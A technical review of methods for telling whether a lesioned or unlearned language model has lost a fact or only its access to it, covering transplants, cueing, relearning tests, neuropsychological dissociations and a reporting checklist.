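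Across four trained models, the transplant produced the "hospital" type of answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97.2%), compared with 0.4% without it. The donor's answer appeared in 1.0% of cases and the original answer in 0.7%. This is very good evidence of recombination, especially because the test can also detect relaying. On small networks built to do one or the other, it classified all 4,096 cases correctly. He and Wu also trained two models that differed only in their training data. An ordinary transplant gave the same result for both, but their three-way test showed that one relayed (511 of 512 cases) and the other recombined (all 512).

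They also found that the message works by changing whose location the location module looks up. The module retrieves a record using a query, a vector that determines which record it picks. With the donor's message in place, restoring the module's original query brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Installing only the changed query, without the message, reproduced the transplant's output, also in 2,047 cases.

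He and Wu used a probe on four similar models to test whether the location module's state already contained the other people's places before the final lookup. The result was negative, with the probe scoring 35.1 to 36.1%, hardly more than the 34.7 to 35.0% possible from the question alone. The same probe recovered the model's own answer from the final lookup with at least 94% accuracy, so the method worked.

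A researcher could adapt the three-way design to champagne by giving donor and recipient different second steps. The lesioned model receives "The currency of the country champagne comes from is", and the intact recipient keeps the sake question. After the transplant, "Tokyo" would mean that the vector had no effect, "euro" that it carried the donor's finished answer, and "Paris" that it changed the recipient's country from Japan to France and the recipient then supplied the capital.

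### When a cut does more damage than the missing message

Cutting the channel reduced the accuracy of He and Wu's models on two-fact questions from 98% to between 21 and 27%. Accuracy on questions that needed one fact fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. The location module still had its own records, and the best possible predictor using only those records and the question would have been right 46 to 53% of the time, but the models did no better than random guessing among four possible answers.

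The likely reason is that training never required them to answer without a message, so they hadn't learned to make good use of the remaining information. The choice of ablation method doesn't explain the gap, since in the four similar models, replacing the message with zeros, an average or a message from another input left 108 to 140 correct answers out of 512, compared with 238 to 271 for the best predictor. A lesioned language model that falls to chance on the Paris question may likewise still hold relevant information that it can't use without its normal input. Its score can't reveal this, but reading its activations could.

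The effect of a cut can also understate what a channel does. He and Wu gave two further models a second route between the modules. Cutting the original channel then reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512, so ablation alone would have suggested that the channel was nearly unnecessary. But the transplant through that channel still changed 76 and 134 answers in the way expected from recombination, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size.

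### From 6.9 million parameters to a language model

Each of AFGW's basic test worlds has only four people, four objects and four places, and the facts are sentences in the input, so the researchers can change who holds the football and know exactly what the answer should become. A pretrained model has champagne's origin in its weights, mixed with everything else, and nobody can change it as cleanly. This is probably a bigger obstacle than size, although AFGW has only 6.9 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as the open models in most of the studies above.

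The separation between modules is artificial as well. In AFGW, the channel is the only route between the two sets of facts, which makes it possible to calculate how well the location module could do alone. In a transformer, all the layers share the residual stream, and backup routes are common. He and Wu argue that the transplant doesn't need an exclusive channel, only an activation that carries the message and an identifiable place where the model reads it. Finding those two things for France is most of the work. The result for one model also can't be assumed to hold for another, because the same design learned to relay or to recombine depending on its training data.

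He and Wu tried the method once on a pretrained transformer, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The model produced a name and later had to look it up in a table of codes. Transplanting the name's representation raised the number of recombined answers from 12 of 128 (9%) to 71 (55%), so the method works outside AFGW, though much less reliably. The name was visible text and the codes were in the prompt, so the experiment did not involve a hidden bridge or a fact stored in the weights.

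## Trying to restore the missing answer

A failed probe or transplant leaves open whether the lesioned model still holds the fact. Another approach is to help the model and see whether it answers "France" again. The help should add as little as possible, because an answer the experimenter supplied is no evidence that the model still holds the fact. The table orders four kinds of help by how much they add.

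| Help | What it adds | What a recovery shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A neutral cue, such as another wording | Another way in, but no facts | The lesioned model still has the fact and can state it |
| Room to write out steps | More computation and a written record | The model can work out the answer from what it still knows |
| One activation from the intact run | Part of the missing computation | The steps after that point still work |
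| Brief retraining on other facts | Changes to the weights | The weights still held the fact, provided a model that never knew it doesn't improve as much |

Switching an ablation off also brings the answer back, whether the model lost the knowledge or only the ability to say it. To distinguish the two, the help has to restore the answer while the ablation is still on. Retraining is mainly useful after weight lesions, where we don't know what the weights still contain.

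### Cues that don't contain the answer

Simple cues cast doubt on early unlearning methods. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rewording a question, or putting five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy on the removed material more than tenfold. Worked examples are less neutral than rewording because they show what kind of answer is wanted and may contain related facts. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests that go further by putting book summaries or background information in the prompt. In the champagne test, "Think about where champagne is made" is a fair cue, but "Champagne is made around Reims" lets the model infer France.

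Even a prompt that looks meaningless could carry answers if a computer search has optimised it. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, while recording the right option for 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430. This shows only that the answers would fit. They also optimised a prompt on a model that had memorised a test, and the prompt raised an ordinary model's score on that test from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have contained answers, or it may have helped a small model use what it already knew. Their principle of "minimal information injection" is sound either way, and giving the same cue to a model that never knew the fact is a good way to check whether the cue supplies the answer.

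### Naming related things

Some cues work by mentioning other things connected with the fact. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this with questions about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010. For each subject, they built a graph linking people, places and events that appear together in the source texts. They then gave each prompt an entanglement score,

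score = Σ freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n),

where the sum runs over the entities n named in the prompt, freq(n) is how often the prompt names n, and hops(n) is its distance in the graph from the nearest central entity. A prompt that names one central character and one character two steps away scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

Shah and colleagues tested four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters before and after two kinds of unlearning. WHP, named after the 2023 paper *Who's Harry Potter?*, trains the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text. GA+KL directly trains the model away from the facts and penalizes changes to its other outputs. They also rewrote prompts to raise or lower the prompts' scores and measured how often the models then recalled the fact.

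| Model | Correlation between score and recall | Recall when the score is raised | Recall when the score is lowered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 | – | – |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 | 11% → 69% | 74% → 12% |
| After GA+KL | −0.14 to −0.25 | 13% → 4% | 37% → 62% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that WHP suppresses the output but leaves the route to the fact intact, while GA+KL damages the route itself, especially for well-connected facts. On this reading, WHP causes access loss and GA+KL causes something closer to storage loss.

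The WHP result fits this well, but the cues that raised scores named something the original prompt had left vague. For example, replacing "the legislation" with the name of a bill can make a question easier for any model.

The GA+KL result is harder to accept because other figures in the same study conflict with it. Before any rewriting, the high-scoring prompts produced the fact 37% of the time and the low-scoring ones only 13%, which is not what we would expect from a negative correlation. Prompts phrased as coming from an official had the highest average scores, yet after GA+KL they raised recall in all eight combinations of model and subject, by 5 to 17 points. The score also describes the prompt more than the stored fact. Retraining could test whether GA+KL removes more from the weights than WHP, but the study did not try it.

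Letting a model write out steps gives it no outside facts, and in Calderon and colleagues' tests it mostly recovered facts that the models had already encoded. But a lesioned model could still use those steps to rebuild the champagne fact through Reims.

### Restoring one activation at a time

If cues and written steps fail, the researcher can repair the computation piece by piece, by transplanting one activation at a time from the intact model's run on the same prompt. *TULIP* (2026) traces the idea to Meng and colleagues, who added noise to the subject of "The Space Needle is located in" and then restored one layer at a time to see which layers brought back "Seattle". A convenient measure is

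restored share = (s_patched − s_lesioned) / (s_intact − s_lesioned),

where s is the lead of "France" over the best wrong answer. If the lead is 5 in the intact model, −1 after the lesion and 3.5 with one activation restored, the restored share is 4.5 / 6, or 75%.

Restoring an activation after the break can bring back the answer, but restoring one before it doesn't help because the signal must still pass through the break. Suppose that restoring the looked-up attributes at "champagne" changes nothing, but restoring what the attention blocks deliver to the final position brings back "France". The break then lies in the transfer between the two positions, which is access loss. If restoring the attributes is enough to bring back "France", the fault lies in the lookup or before it. Some sites don't help locate the break, such as the final position in the last layers, where the vector already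 contains the word "France" and restoring it works after almost any lesion.

As with the vision systems in *Too Late to Recall*, a successful restoration doesn't show that the lesioned model still stored the fact. *TULIP* transplanted states into a model that had never learned the facts. Beyond a certain layer, that model turned the states into answers as well as the original did. This layer varied widely from one input to another, so an average over many facts could put the break at the wrong layer for the champagne fact.

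*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) restored three parts of a block in unlearned models, each in a separate experiment: attention, the fixed vectors that MLP units write, and the coefficients that multiply those vectors. According to Lee, Kim and Jo's summary in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), unlearning had changed coefficients in the final layers but not the vectors, so the model still stored the content but retrieved it in the wrong amounts.

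*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) describes a very small network that lost only its access to stored knowledge. After the network learned to sort pictures of clothing, its accuracy on handwritten digits fell from about 99% to 9%. Amplifying its stored memories of the digits restored the ability without retraining.

Lee and colleagues themselves worked in the other direction and put the unlearned model's states into the original model, one layer at a time. They compared the damage with that caused by states from a third model, which had never seen the facts:

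erasure at a layer = (drop caused by the unlearned model's state) / (drop caused by the never-trained model's state).

The drops are measured in the log probability of the right answer, and their ratio is limited to between 0 and 1. The final score is an average that gives more weight to layers where the never-trained model's state causes a larger drop. For one fictional author's genre, "historical fiction", the drops at layer 9 were 0.039 and 0.346, so the layer counted as 11% erased. The overall score for this example was 0.21, but the logit lens gave 0.80, so a researcher relying on the lens would have thought the fact was mostly erased.

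The third model also shows at which layers the original can fill in the fact without help. Even the never-trained state has little effect on the answer there, so those layers are excluded from the score. In tests on models with 1 billion parameters, scores roughly matched the share of facts the models had missed, at 0.15 for 10% and 0.50 for 50%. However, an unlearned model starts as a copy of the original, so its states may work well with the original's later layers for reasons unrelated to the fact.

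### Answers that come back without revealing the fault

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives a reason not to read too much into a successful restoration, although it involved no lesions. Frozen models learned separate skills as soft prompts, blocks of 20 learned vectors placed before the input. One skill shifts a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which would turn that result into 66747328. Nearly all the skills worked alone, but when the models had to apply two in one call, mean accuracy was at most 7.6%. When they used two calls and wrote out the intermediate result in the first, mean accuracy was 88.2% to 100%. The second call adds computation as well as a written intermediate step, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

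The researchers then transplanted activations from runs in which the first skill still worked. In the three smaller models, this raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases, and in 18 of those it also clearly beat a transplant from a run with the wrong skill. The best layer and position differed from case to case, however, so these successes did not identify one consistent location for the fault. When the researchers fixed one site for each model, the transplant beat every control in only 7 of 39 cases, even on a looser measure. Silencing the numbers that best revealed the first skill changed nothing in any of 32 cases. In the largest model, wider searches succeeded for one case in eight when they tested single sites and one in five when they tested ranges of layers.

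Some donors may also have supplied too much. In 12 of the 19 successes, the donor run had already applied a second operation whose result was closely related to the right answer. A transplant can therefore restore an ability without repairing the fault. A champagne study should choose its site using one set of facts, then test it on another.

An empty gap of 20 positions between a skill and its input suppressed the skill in 63 of 66 cases. Ordinary questions are probably less sensitive to such gaps, but a cue that lengthens the prompt should still have a control of the same length.

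### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Retraining a model on "Champagne comes from France" can't show whether it still had the fact, because a model that had never known it would learn it too. To avoid this, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) required that the retraining data give no direct information about the test questions. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made the requirement stricter. They randomly split a group of facts that the same procedure had removed into T, for retraining, and V, for testing. Nobody should be able to infer the facts in V from those in T. If unlearning has only taught the model to suppress this kind of fact, retraining on T may undo the suppression for V as well.

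Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events and the birthdays of invented people. They reported

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods when they preserved the model's other abilities. One of them, RMU, had lowered Dingeto's lie-detector readout to about the level of unknown facts. The models and questions differed, but the two results together suggest that the readout failed because RMU had hidden the facts.

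For the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a separate round of training, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. The formula doesn't correct for guessing, so if the original model scores close to 100%, guessing among four options gives a recovery rate of about 25%. A rate below 35% is therefore close to what a model with no knowledge would get. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned this way are more superficial and easier to remove. The same may be true of facts about Lee and colleagues' fictional authors.

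### The model that never knew

To check that T contained no clues to V, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays. Its best score on V was 31.2%, not far above chance. Other test sets fail this check, including TOFU, a popular set of questions about fictional writers. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU was written, so it could not have learned about these writers beforehand. Yet when Feng and colleagues trained it on some of the questions, its answers to others improved significantly. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess.

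Suppose retraining raises a lesioned model from 30% to 70% on held-out facts, and a model that never knew them from 25% to 40%. New learning and better guessing can account for a score of about 40%, so only the other 30 points are evidence of surviving knowledge. The year the World Health Organization was founded is a better test item than the origin of Champagne, which a model can guess. The test also needs several facts removed by the same lesion, so it can't be used when the lesion removed only one.

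Retraining can also repair general damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that gradient ascent had badly damaged. Retraining raised its accuracy on the removed material by 17 points, but its general accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%, so part of the gain on the removed material came from the model's general recovery.

Recovery also depends on the retraining data. *BLUR* (2025) reports that a model recovers more when these data overlap more with the material used for unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes much of the effect to the form of the sentences. After one run of gradient ascent, retraining on sentences about the same topic restored none of the forgotten words, while retraining on sentences with a similar structure restored them within a few updates. A researcher who retrained only on wine facts might therefore wrongly conclude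 that the fact about champagne was gone. Retraining on facts whose answer is "France" has a different drawback, because it could repair the model's ability to say the word.

Measured recovery also depends on the form of the test. Feng and colleagues found that retrained models recovered their original accuracy when they chose a letter, but not when the researchers scored the text of each answer. To compare two lesions, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) recommends matching the lesioned models' accuracy before retraining and reporting their accuracy on held-out facts afterwards. Without matching, a model that rises from 30% to 70% shows a larger gain than one that rises from 50% to 70%, although both end with the same accuracy.

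### What counts as erased

Researchers disagree about how hard someone must try before calling a fact erased. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that retraining in effect produces a new model, so only changes to the prompt can test the existing one. *ReLearn* (2025) also judges by behaviour and asks that the model respond as if it had never met the information. Deeb and Roger instead define erasure by the weights. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols,

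I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ the original weights, U the unlearning procedure and I the mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer.

The "new model" objection holds for careless retraining but has little force against a well-controlled test. If T reveals nothing about V, and a model that never knew the facts doesn't improve after the same retraining, the recovered answers can only have come from the old weights. The prompt criterion has a worse problem, because nobody can try every prompt, but it is still the relevant one for a system that outsiders can reach only through text. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may suffice for safety, but point out that this is difficult to measure.

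A third criterion counts a fact as erased if the model relearns it no faster than a model that never had it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) bases a score for image classifiers on how long relearning takes. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), ordinary unlearned models relearned quickly, but new networks trained from random weights to imitate them took substantially longer. This makes sense if the unlearned models' weights had kept something that the new networks never received.

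Slow relearning is weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than fast relearning is that it survived. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with models retrained without the removed pictures. Every unlearned model recovered more than this control on faces, but less on handwritten digits. A model that relearns more slowly than one that never knew the material has acquired some resistance to learning it, and could still hold the information. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tested erasure in a small network whose encoding researchers can inspect. Retraining on the erased concept alone restored it easily after every erasure method, but after one of the methods, retraining on all the data, including the concept, restored it only with difficulty. Even the accuracy-based test can miss stored facts. Deeb and Roger expect it to fail if an unlearning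 method hides each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering the facts in T would not uncover those in V.

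## Reaching a verdict from the pattern of results

No test described so far can identify a loss on its own, so the verdict has to come from the whole pattern of the lesioned model's passes and failures. Neuropsychologists have reasoned from such patterns in patients for over a century, and their disputes about what a pattern can prove apply to language models too.

### Dissociations and difficulty

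Suppose a lesioned model can't complete "Champagne comes from the country of" but still picks France from four options. This single dissociation can occur even if recall and recognition both depend on one quantity r, such as the strength of the link from champagne to France. If recall needs r above 0.7 and recognition needs it only above 0.3, a lesion that lowers r from 1 to 0.5 abolishes recall and leaves recognition intact. We can therefore conclude only that recognition is easier, not that the two depend on different parts of the network.

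A double dissociation is harder to explain by damage to a single quantity r. Suppose recall is worse after lesion X than after lesion Y, while performance on composed questions is worse after Y than after X. If both scores rise with r, the recall scores imply that r is lower after X, and the composed-question scores imply that it is lower after Y. These contradict each other, so the tasks must depend on at least two things that lesions can damage separately.

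This argument compares the two lesions on one task at a time. It isn't enough for recall to be the better score after one lesion and the worse score after the other. Suppose lesion X leaves recall at 90% and composed questions at 80%, while lesion Y leaves them at 20% and 40%. The order of the tasks reverses, but both scores are lower after Y. A single quantity r could still explain this if recall falls more steeply than composed questions as r declines.

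Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, used a double dissociation to interpret the deficits of four patients recovering from herpes simplex encephalitis, a brain infection. One of them, J.B.R., identified 90% of pictured objects but only 6% of pictured animals and plants. He defined a briefcase as a "small case used by students to carry papers" but answered "don't know" when asked about a parrot. Another patient, V.E.R., had shown the reverse pattern with spoken names, and Warrington and Shallice argued that this ruled out the explanation that living things are simply harder to identify.

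When shown real objects and foods, J.B.R. mimed a suitable action for 65% of the objects but only 20% of the foods, so his trouble with foods was not just a problem of expression. A language model can't mime, but a composed question is a similar test because it lets the model use its knowledge of France without naming the country.

Many researchers went further and inferred from double dissociations that the mind has separate modules for the abilities involved. Plaut (1995) challenged this inference in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* by damaging a small artificial network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Some lesions mainly harmed abstract words and others mainly harmed concrete ones, although the network had no separate component for either. According to *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, damage to either of two sets of connections could produce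 either deficit. Lesions of equal size also had different effects, which is a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from single patients.

Some modellers reject the counterexample and maintain that a valid double dissociation can't arise in a fully distributed network. But a champagne study doesn't need to settle whether the network has modules. Chater argues that double dissociation fails as a general test for modules, yet even a single dissociation can be strong evidence if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. Similarly, if one of the five explanations for a wrong answer couldn't have produced the pattern of results, the pattern counts against it, whether or not the network has a separate part for composed questions.

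### Signs of storage and access disorders

Neuropsychologists have also looked for signs that distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that a patient can't reach. Warrington and Shallice's signs of degraded storage included consistent failure on the same items, strong effects of word frequency, and the loss of specific knowledge before general knowledge. Others added the patient's response to cues.

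| Sign | Storage disorder | Access disorder | Use in a lesioned language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | The same items fail each time | An item may fail once and succeed later | Informative across different wordings |
| Cueing | Cues help little | Cues often help | Informative if the cue doesn't supply the answer |
| Item frequency | Rare items suffer most | The effect is weak or absent | A poor guide, since intact models also recall obscure facts less well |
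| Category knowledge | "Bird" outlasts "robin" | The pattern varies with the task | Suggests partial damage but not which kind |

The best evidence for these signs comes from comparing two groups of patients. Semantic dementia gradually wears away knowledge of concepts, whereas some strokes seem to leave the knowledge in place but disrupt its use. *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* (Rogers, Patterson and colleagues, 2015) reviews studies in which people with semantic dementia tended to fail on the same concepts from test to test and gained little from cues. The stroke patients were much less consistent, and they did better with the right cues and worse with misleading ones.

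*The semantic storage loss score* describes a clinical procedure based on some of these signs. The patient names 64 pictures, and for each failure the examiner supplies the first two sounds of the name, such as "os" for ostrich. A separate test asks the patient to match words to pictures. If the patient fails an item both with the cue and in matching, knowledge of that item may have been lost from storage. A naming cue would be a poor test of whether a model knows where champagne comes from, because almost any model that knows the names of countries will complete "Fr" as "France".

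Critics of the distinction between storage and access found the reported signs unconvincing. They also argued that no criterion for telling the two apart is neutral, because what counts as evidence of lost storage depends on a theory of how storage and retrieval work. Inspecting a model's weights doesn't remove this difficulty. Geva and colleagues found attention heads whose own parameters linked a subject to its attribute. Someone who thinks facts are stored in MLP blocks would classify damage to such a head as a loss of access, while someone who counts the head's parameters as part of the store would classify it as a loss of storage.

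Two of the signs, frequency effects and preserved category knowledge, can appear in either disorder. Rogers and colleagues point to simulations in which distorted representations and noisy processing both made it difficult to retrieve the details that separate an item from its neighbours, especially for unfamiliar items. In language models, frequency effects may even point to the wrong disorder, because in Calderon and colleagues' tests, obscurity mainly affected recall, not encoding.

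The word "access" covers several faults. *Language in developmental and acquired disorders* (2013), a blog post about a review by Mirman and Britt, calls the notion "quite vague" but says that at least two kinds of deficit indisputably exist. *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia* distinguishes a problem with controlling the use of meaning, which affects both words and pictures, from one that mainly affects words. According to *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, none of the four main theories of access disorders explains all the behaviour. If the evidence allows, a report on a lesioned model should therefore identify which step failed, such as the lookup at "champagne" or the transfer to the final position.

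Patients also differ from lesioned models in that their brains have usually had time to adapt before testing. In *Exploring the impact of plasticity-related recovery after brain damage*, Welbourne and Lambon Ralph retrained a damaged network to find out whether recovery could help produce the dissociations that clinicians observe. A model tested immediately after an ablation has had no such recovery, but an unlearned model has, in a sense, because unlearning itself involves training.

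### Consistency in a model that can be rerun exactly

Warrington and Shallice measured consistency by testing patients on the same items twice and calculating a contingency coefficient,

C = √(χ² / (N + χ²)),

where N is the number of items and χ² measures how far the overlap between the two sets of results departs from chance. For two pass/fail tests, C runs from 0, meaning no relation, to about 0.71. On 40 drawings that he saw twice in one day, J.B.R. scored 0.61. Warrington and Shallice calculated C only when both scores lay between 20 and 80%, because a patient who fails nearly everything will fail the same items twice whatever the cause.

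The same procedure is useless for a language model if the prompt doesn't change. Roll and colleagues made their lesioned models always choose the most probable token, which makes the output deterministic. Such a model will give the same answer about champagne every time, whether it has lost the fact or only the route to it. With random sampling, the answers vary, but only because of the random draw. If the lesioned model gives "France" a probability of 0.4, it will answer correctly about 40% of the time, but this doesn't mean that it finds the fact on some attempts and not on others.

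Different wordings change the model's computation, so the researcher should measure consistency across them. Suppose a lesioned model answers 50 of 100 facts correctly with each of two wordings. If it gets 45 facts right both times and 45 wrong both times, the contingency coefficient C is about 0.62. If it gets 25 right both times and 25 wrong both times, C is zero, and the model has answered 75 of the 100 facts correctly at least once. This second pattern is good evidence of access loss if the model isn't guessing.

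High consistency is less informative because fragile facts, whose right answers had only a small lead in the intact model, tend to fail in every wording. Van Scherpenberg, Fieder and colleagues (2019) addressed the same problem in *The relationship between response consistency in picture naming and storage impairment*. They tested 10 people with semantic dementia in three sessions each, and still found strong consistency after controlling for word frequency, familiarity and the age at which people learn a word. For a language model, the natural control is the right answer's lead before the lesion.

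Those patients were less consistent in the kinds of error they made than in whether they were right or wrong. So a lesioned model that wrongly answers "Italy" to one wording of a question and "Spain" to another may have lost the fact and be guessing differently each time. The change in its answer does not show access loss.

Consistent failure across every wording doesn't show that the stored knowledge is lost, even when fragility is controlled for. An ablation that blocks a step common to all the wordings causes the same failure without changing the weights.

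### Four invented lesions

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 200 facts like the one about champagne, covering products from many countries. The intact model passes every fact in every form, including the composed question that uses it as the first hop, and it also knows every second fact, such as the capital of France. The researcher then makes four separate lesions in the weights, with these results in percent:

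| Lesion | Recall | Recognition, four options | Recognition, corrected for guessing | Second fact | Composed, expected | Composed, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 28 | 4 | 95 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 12 | 85 | 80 | 95 | 11 | 74 |
| C | 92 | 94 | 92 | 90 | 83 | 15 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 36 | 36 |

The expected score on composed questions is the product baseline, which is recall multiplied by the score on the second fact. Lesions B and C form a double dissociation because recall is far lower after B than after C, while the score on composed questions is far lower after C than after B. No single quantity that raises both scores could explain this pattern.

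Lesion A leaves the model unable to state, recognise or use nearly all the facts. Its recognition score of 28% on 200 four-option questions is about one standard error above chance. Storage loss would produce this pattern, but so would access loss if the lesion blocked every route the questions use. If the model could give many of the answers when the questions were reworded, that would favour access loss. Retraining the model on half the facts could also favour access loss, if its score on the other half then rose more than the score of a model that never knew them.

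Expression loss can also produce the pattern of A if speaking and reasoning share a representation, as the swaps in Claude suggest they may. If the lesion destroys the representation of France, the model can't name the country, use it to find the capital or match it with one of the four options. The 95% score on second facts doesn't rule this out, because the prompt "The capital of France is" already contains the word "France".

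The researcher can ask the model which country Reims is in. A wrong answer would point to a fault in the model's representation of France or in its ability to produce the word for it. A right answer would show that the shared representation still works, making storage or access loss more likely. The researcher would need to repeat the test for several countries, because one lesion may have damaged the representation of France but not that of Japan.

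Expression loss best explains the results after lesion B. The model can state only 24 of the facts but answers 148 composed questions correctly. Even if 24 of those answers involve the facts it can state, at least 124 must involve facts it can't, which is 70% of the 176 it fails to recall. The recognition results are also consistent with expression loss. If the model still has 80% of the first facts and 95% of the second facts, it should answer about 76% of the composed questions, close to the 74% observed.

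Three findings would change that verdict. If the model gets "Paris" right but misses the currency and the anthem, it may be using a shortcut from champagne to Paris. If it can answer the direct question in other wordings, the lesion has disturbed one route to the fact. If it can't repeat "France" from the prompt, the lesion may have only deleted the output word. A correct answer to the Reims question would mean that either the fault is specific to expressing facts about champagne or the diagnosis is wrong.

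Lesion C shows nearly the reverse pattern. The model knows both facts in most chains but answers only 15% of the composed questions, where the baseline predicts 83%. Composition loss fits these results well, especially if most wrong answers are the bridge. A delay in finding the bridge would produce the same results, so the researcher should supply France at an early layer. If the model then answers "Paris", the later steps still work and the problem is late retrieval.

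The composed questions are also longer and more awkward than the others. To check whether the model has trouble reading them, the researcher can put "Champagne comes from France" before the question. If the model still fails when the prompt states the bridge, the lesion may have damaged its ability to understand a phrase in the question like "the country champagne comes from".

One cause is enough to explain Lesion D's scores, even though recall fell by 40 points and composed questions by 64. Recall, corrected recognition and the second fact all stand at 60%. Composed questions need both facts, so a lesion that weakened everything equally would leave them at 60% of 60%, or 36%, which matches the observed score. If unrelated questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, have also fallen to 60%, the verdict is general damage. If they are still near 100%, the weakening is confined to facts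 of this type and could reflect partial storage loss or unreliable access.

The baseline for D assumes that the two facts in a chain fail independently. With both scores at 60%, the model could recall both facts in 20 to 60% of the chains. If it recalls both in 72 chains and answers all 72 correctly, composition is intact. If it recalls both in 110 but answers only 72 of those correctly, it has failed to combine 38 pairs, and its match with the baseline is a coincidence. The averages would also be the same if 60 of the 72 correct answers relied on facts the model can't recall, which would suggest expression loss for some facts and composition loss for others.

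### Comparing scores fact by fact

All the scores in the example come from the same 200 facts, so the analysis should compare results fact by fact. McNemar's test does this. It ignores items that give the same result both times and checks whether the rest split evenly. Warrington and Shallice used it to compare how well patients identified objects from pictures and from spoken names. Their patient S.B.Y. identified 16 objects only from the picture and 5 only from the name, a significant difference. J.B.R.'s split of 9 to 4 was not significant, since 13 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

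Comparing results question by question can reveal an effect that comparing total scores misses. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly after the target lesion and 136 after a matched control lesion. A test that treats the two scores as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.10. But if the model answers 30 questions correctly only after the control lesion and 14 only after the target lesion, McNemar's test, which uses the pairing, gives a p-value of about 0.02.

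The test doesn't correct for guessing, so researchers shouldn't use it to compare recall directly with multiple choice. Instead, they can repeatedly draw 200 facts with replacement from the original set, calculate the difference between recall and corrected recognition each time, and report the range that contains 95% of the results. Facts that share an answer are not independent, because damage to France may affect all the French products together, so drawing whole countries with all their products is safer than drawing single facts.

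A precise result for 200 facts describes only one lesion, so random lesions need repeating here too. Roll and colleagues compared damage to attention and MLP weights only where the model, layer and severity matched. They estimated uncertainty by resampling those combinations 5,000 times, and ran a sign-flip test, which randomly reverses the direction of matched differences to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one.

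Choosing the lesions after seeing the results is also a problem. The 2,528 lesions that Roll and colleagues made give more than three million possible pairs, and some of those pairs will look like double dissociations by luck. A researcher who searches for such a pair should choose it using half the facts and report the results on the other half.

### When to report "undetermined"

Some patterns of results don't support a single verdict, and the pattern from lesion A is one of them without further tests. Until those are run, the researcher can usefully report that the model can't state, recognise or use the facts, and that a loss confined to composition can't explain this. Storage loss, access loss and damage to a shared representation all remain possible.

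The verdict should also be "undetermined" when the checks needed to interpret a result have failed or the sample is too small. For example, a probe that can't read sake's origin in the lesioned model can't show that champagne's origin is missing. With 200 facts, the composed score of 36% after lesion D has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the data can't exclude a slight composition loss on top of the general weakening. If the champagne fact is the only one tested, a few answers will rarely be enough for a verdict.

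One lesion may also have destroyed some knowledge and impaired access to other knowledge. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients who consistently failed on some items. They could name others, but did much worse on those when the pictures appeared for 20 milliseconds instead of 300. The study interprets this drop as an access disorder alongside the storage disorder. Patients might also need more time to name a picture if their stored knowledge is weakened, so the access diagnosis is less secure than the storage diagnosis. For a language model, the researcher can give separate verdicts for different groups of facts and leave some undetermined.

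### Reporting checklist

A report on a lesion should include:

- where the lesion was, how strong it was, whether it changed weights or activations, and what replaced anything it removed
- how the researcher chose the facts, and the intact model's scores on a fresh run
- recall, recognition and composed scores for the same facts, with counts, the measured chance level and the score on the second fact
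- the number of facts that passed recall only, the composed question only, both or neither
- results for each wording, including the wrong answers
- the control lesions, how closely they matched the real one, and how many random versions the researcher ran
- which positive controls worked for any probe or transplant
- every kind of help that the researcher tried, and how much the same help improved a model that never knew the facts
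- which of the five explanations the results exclude, which remain, and the next test that could separate them
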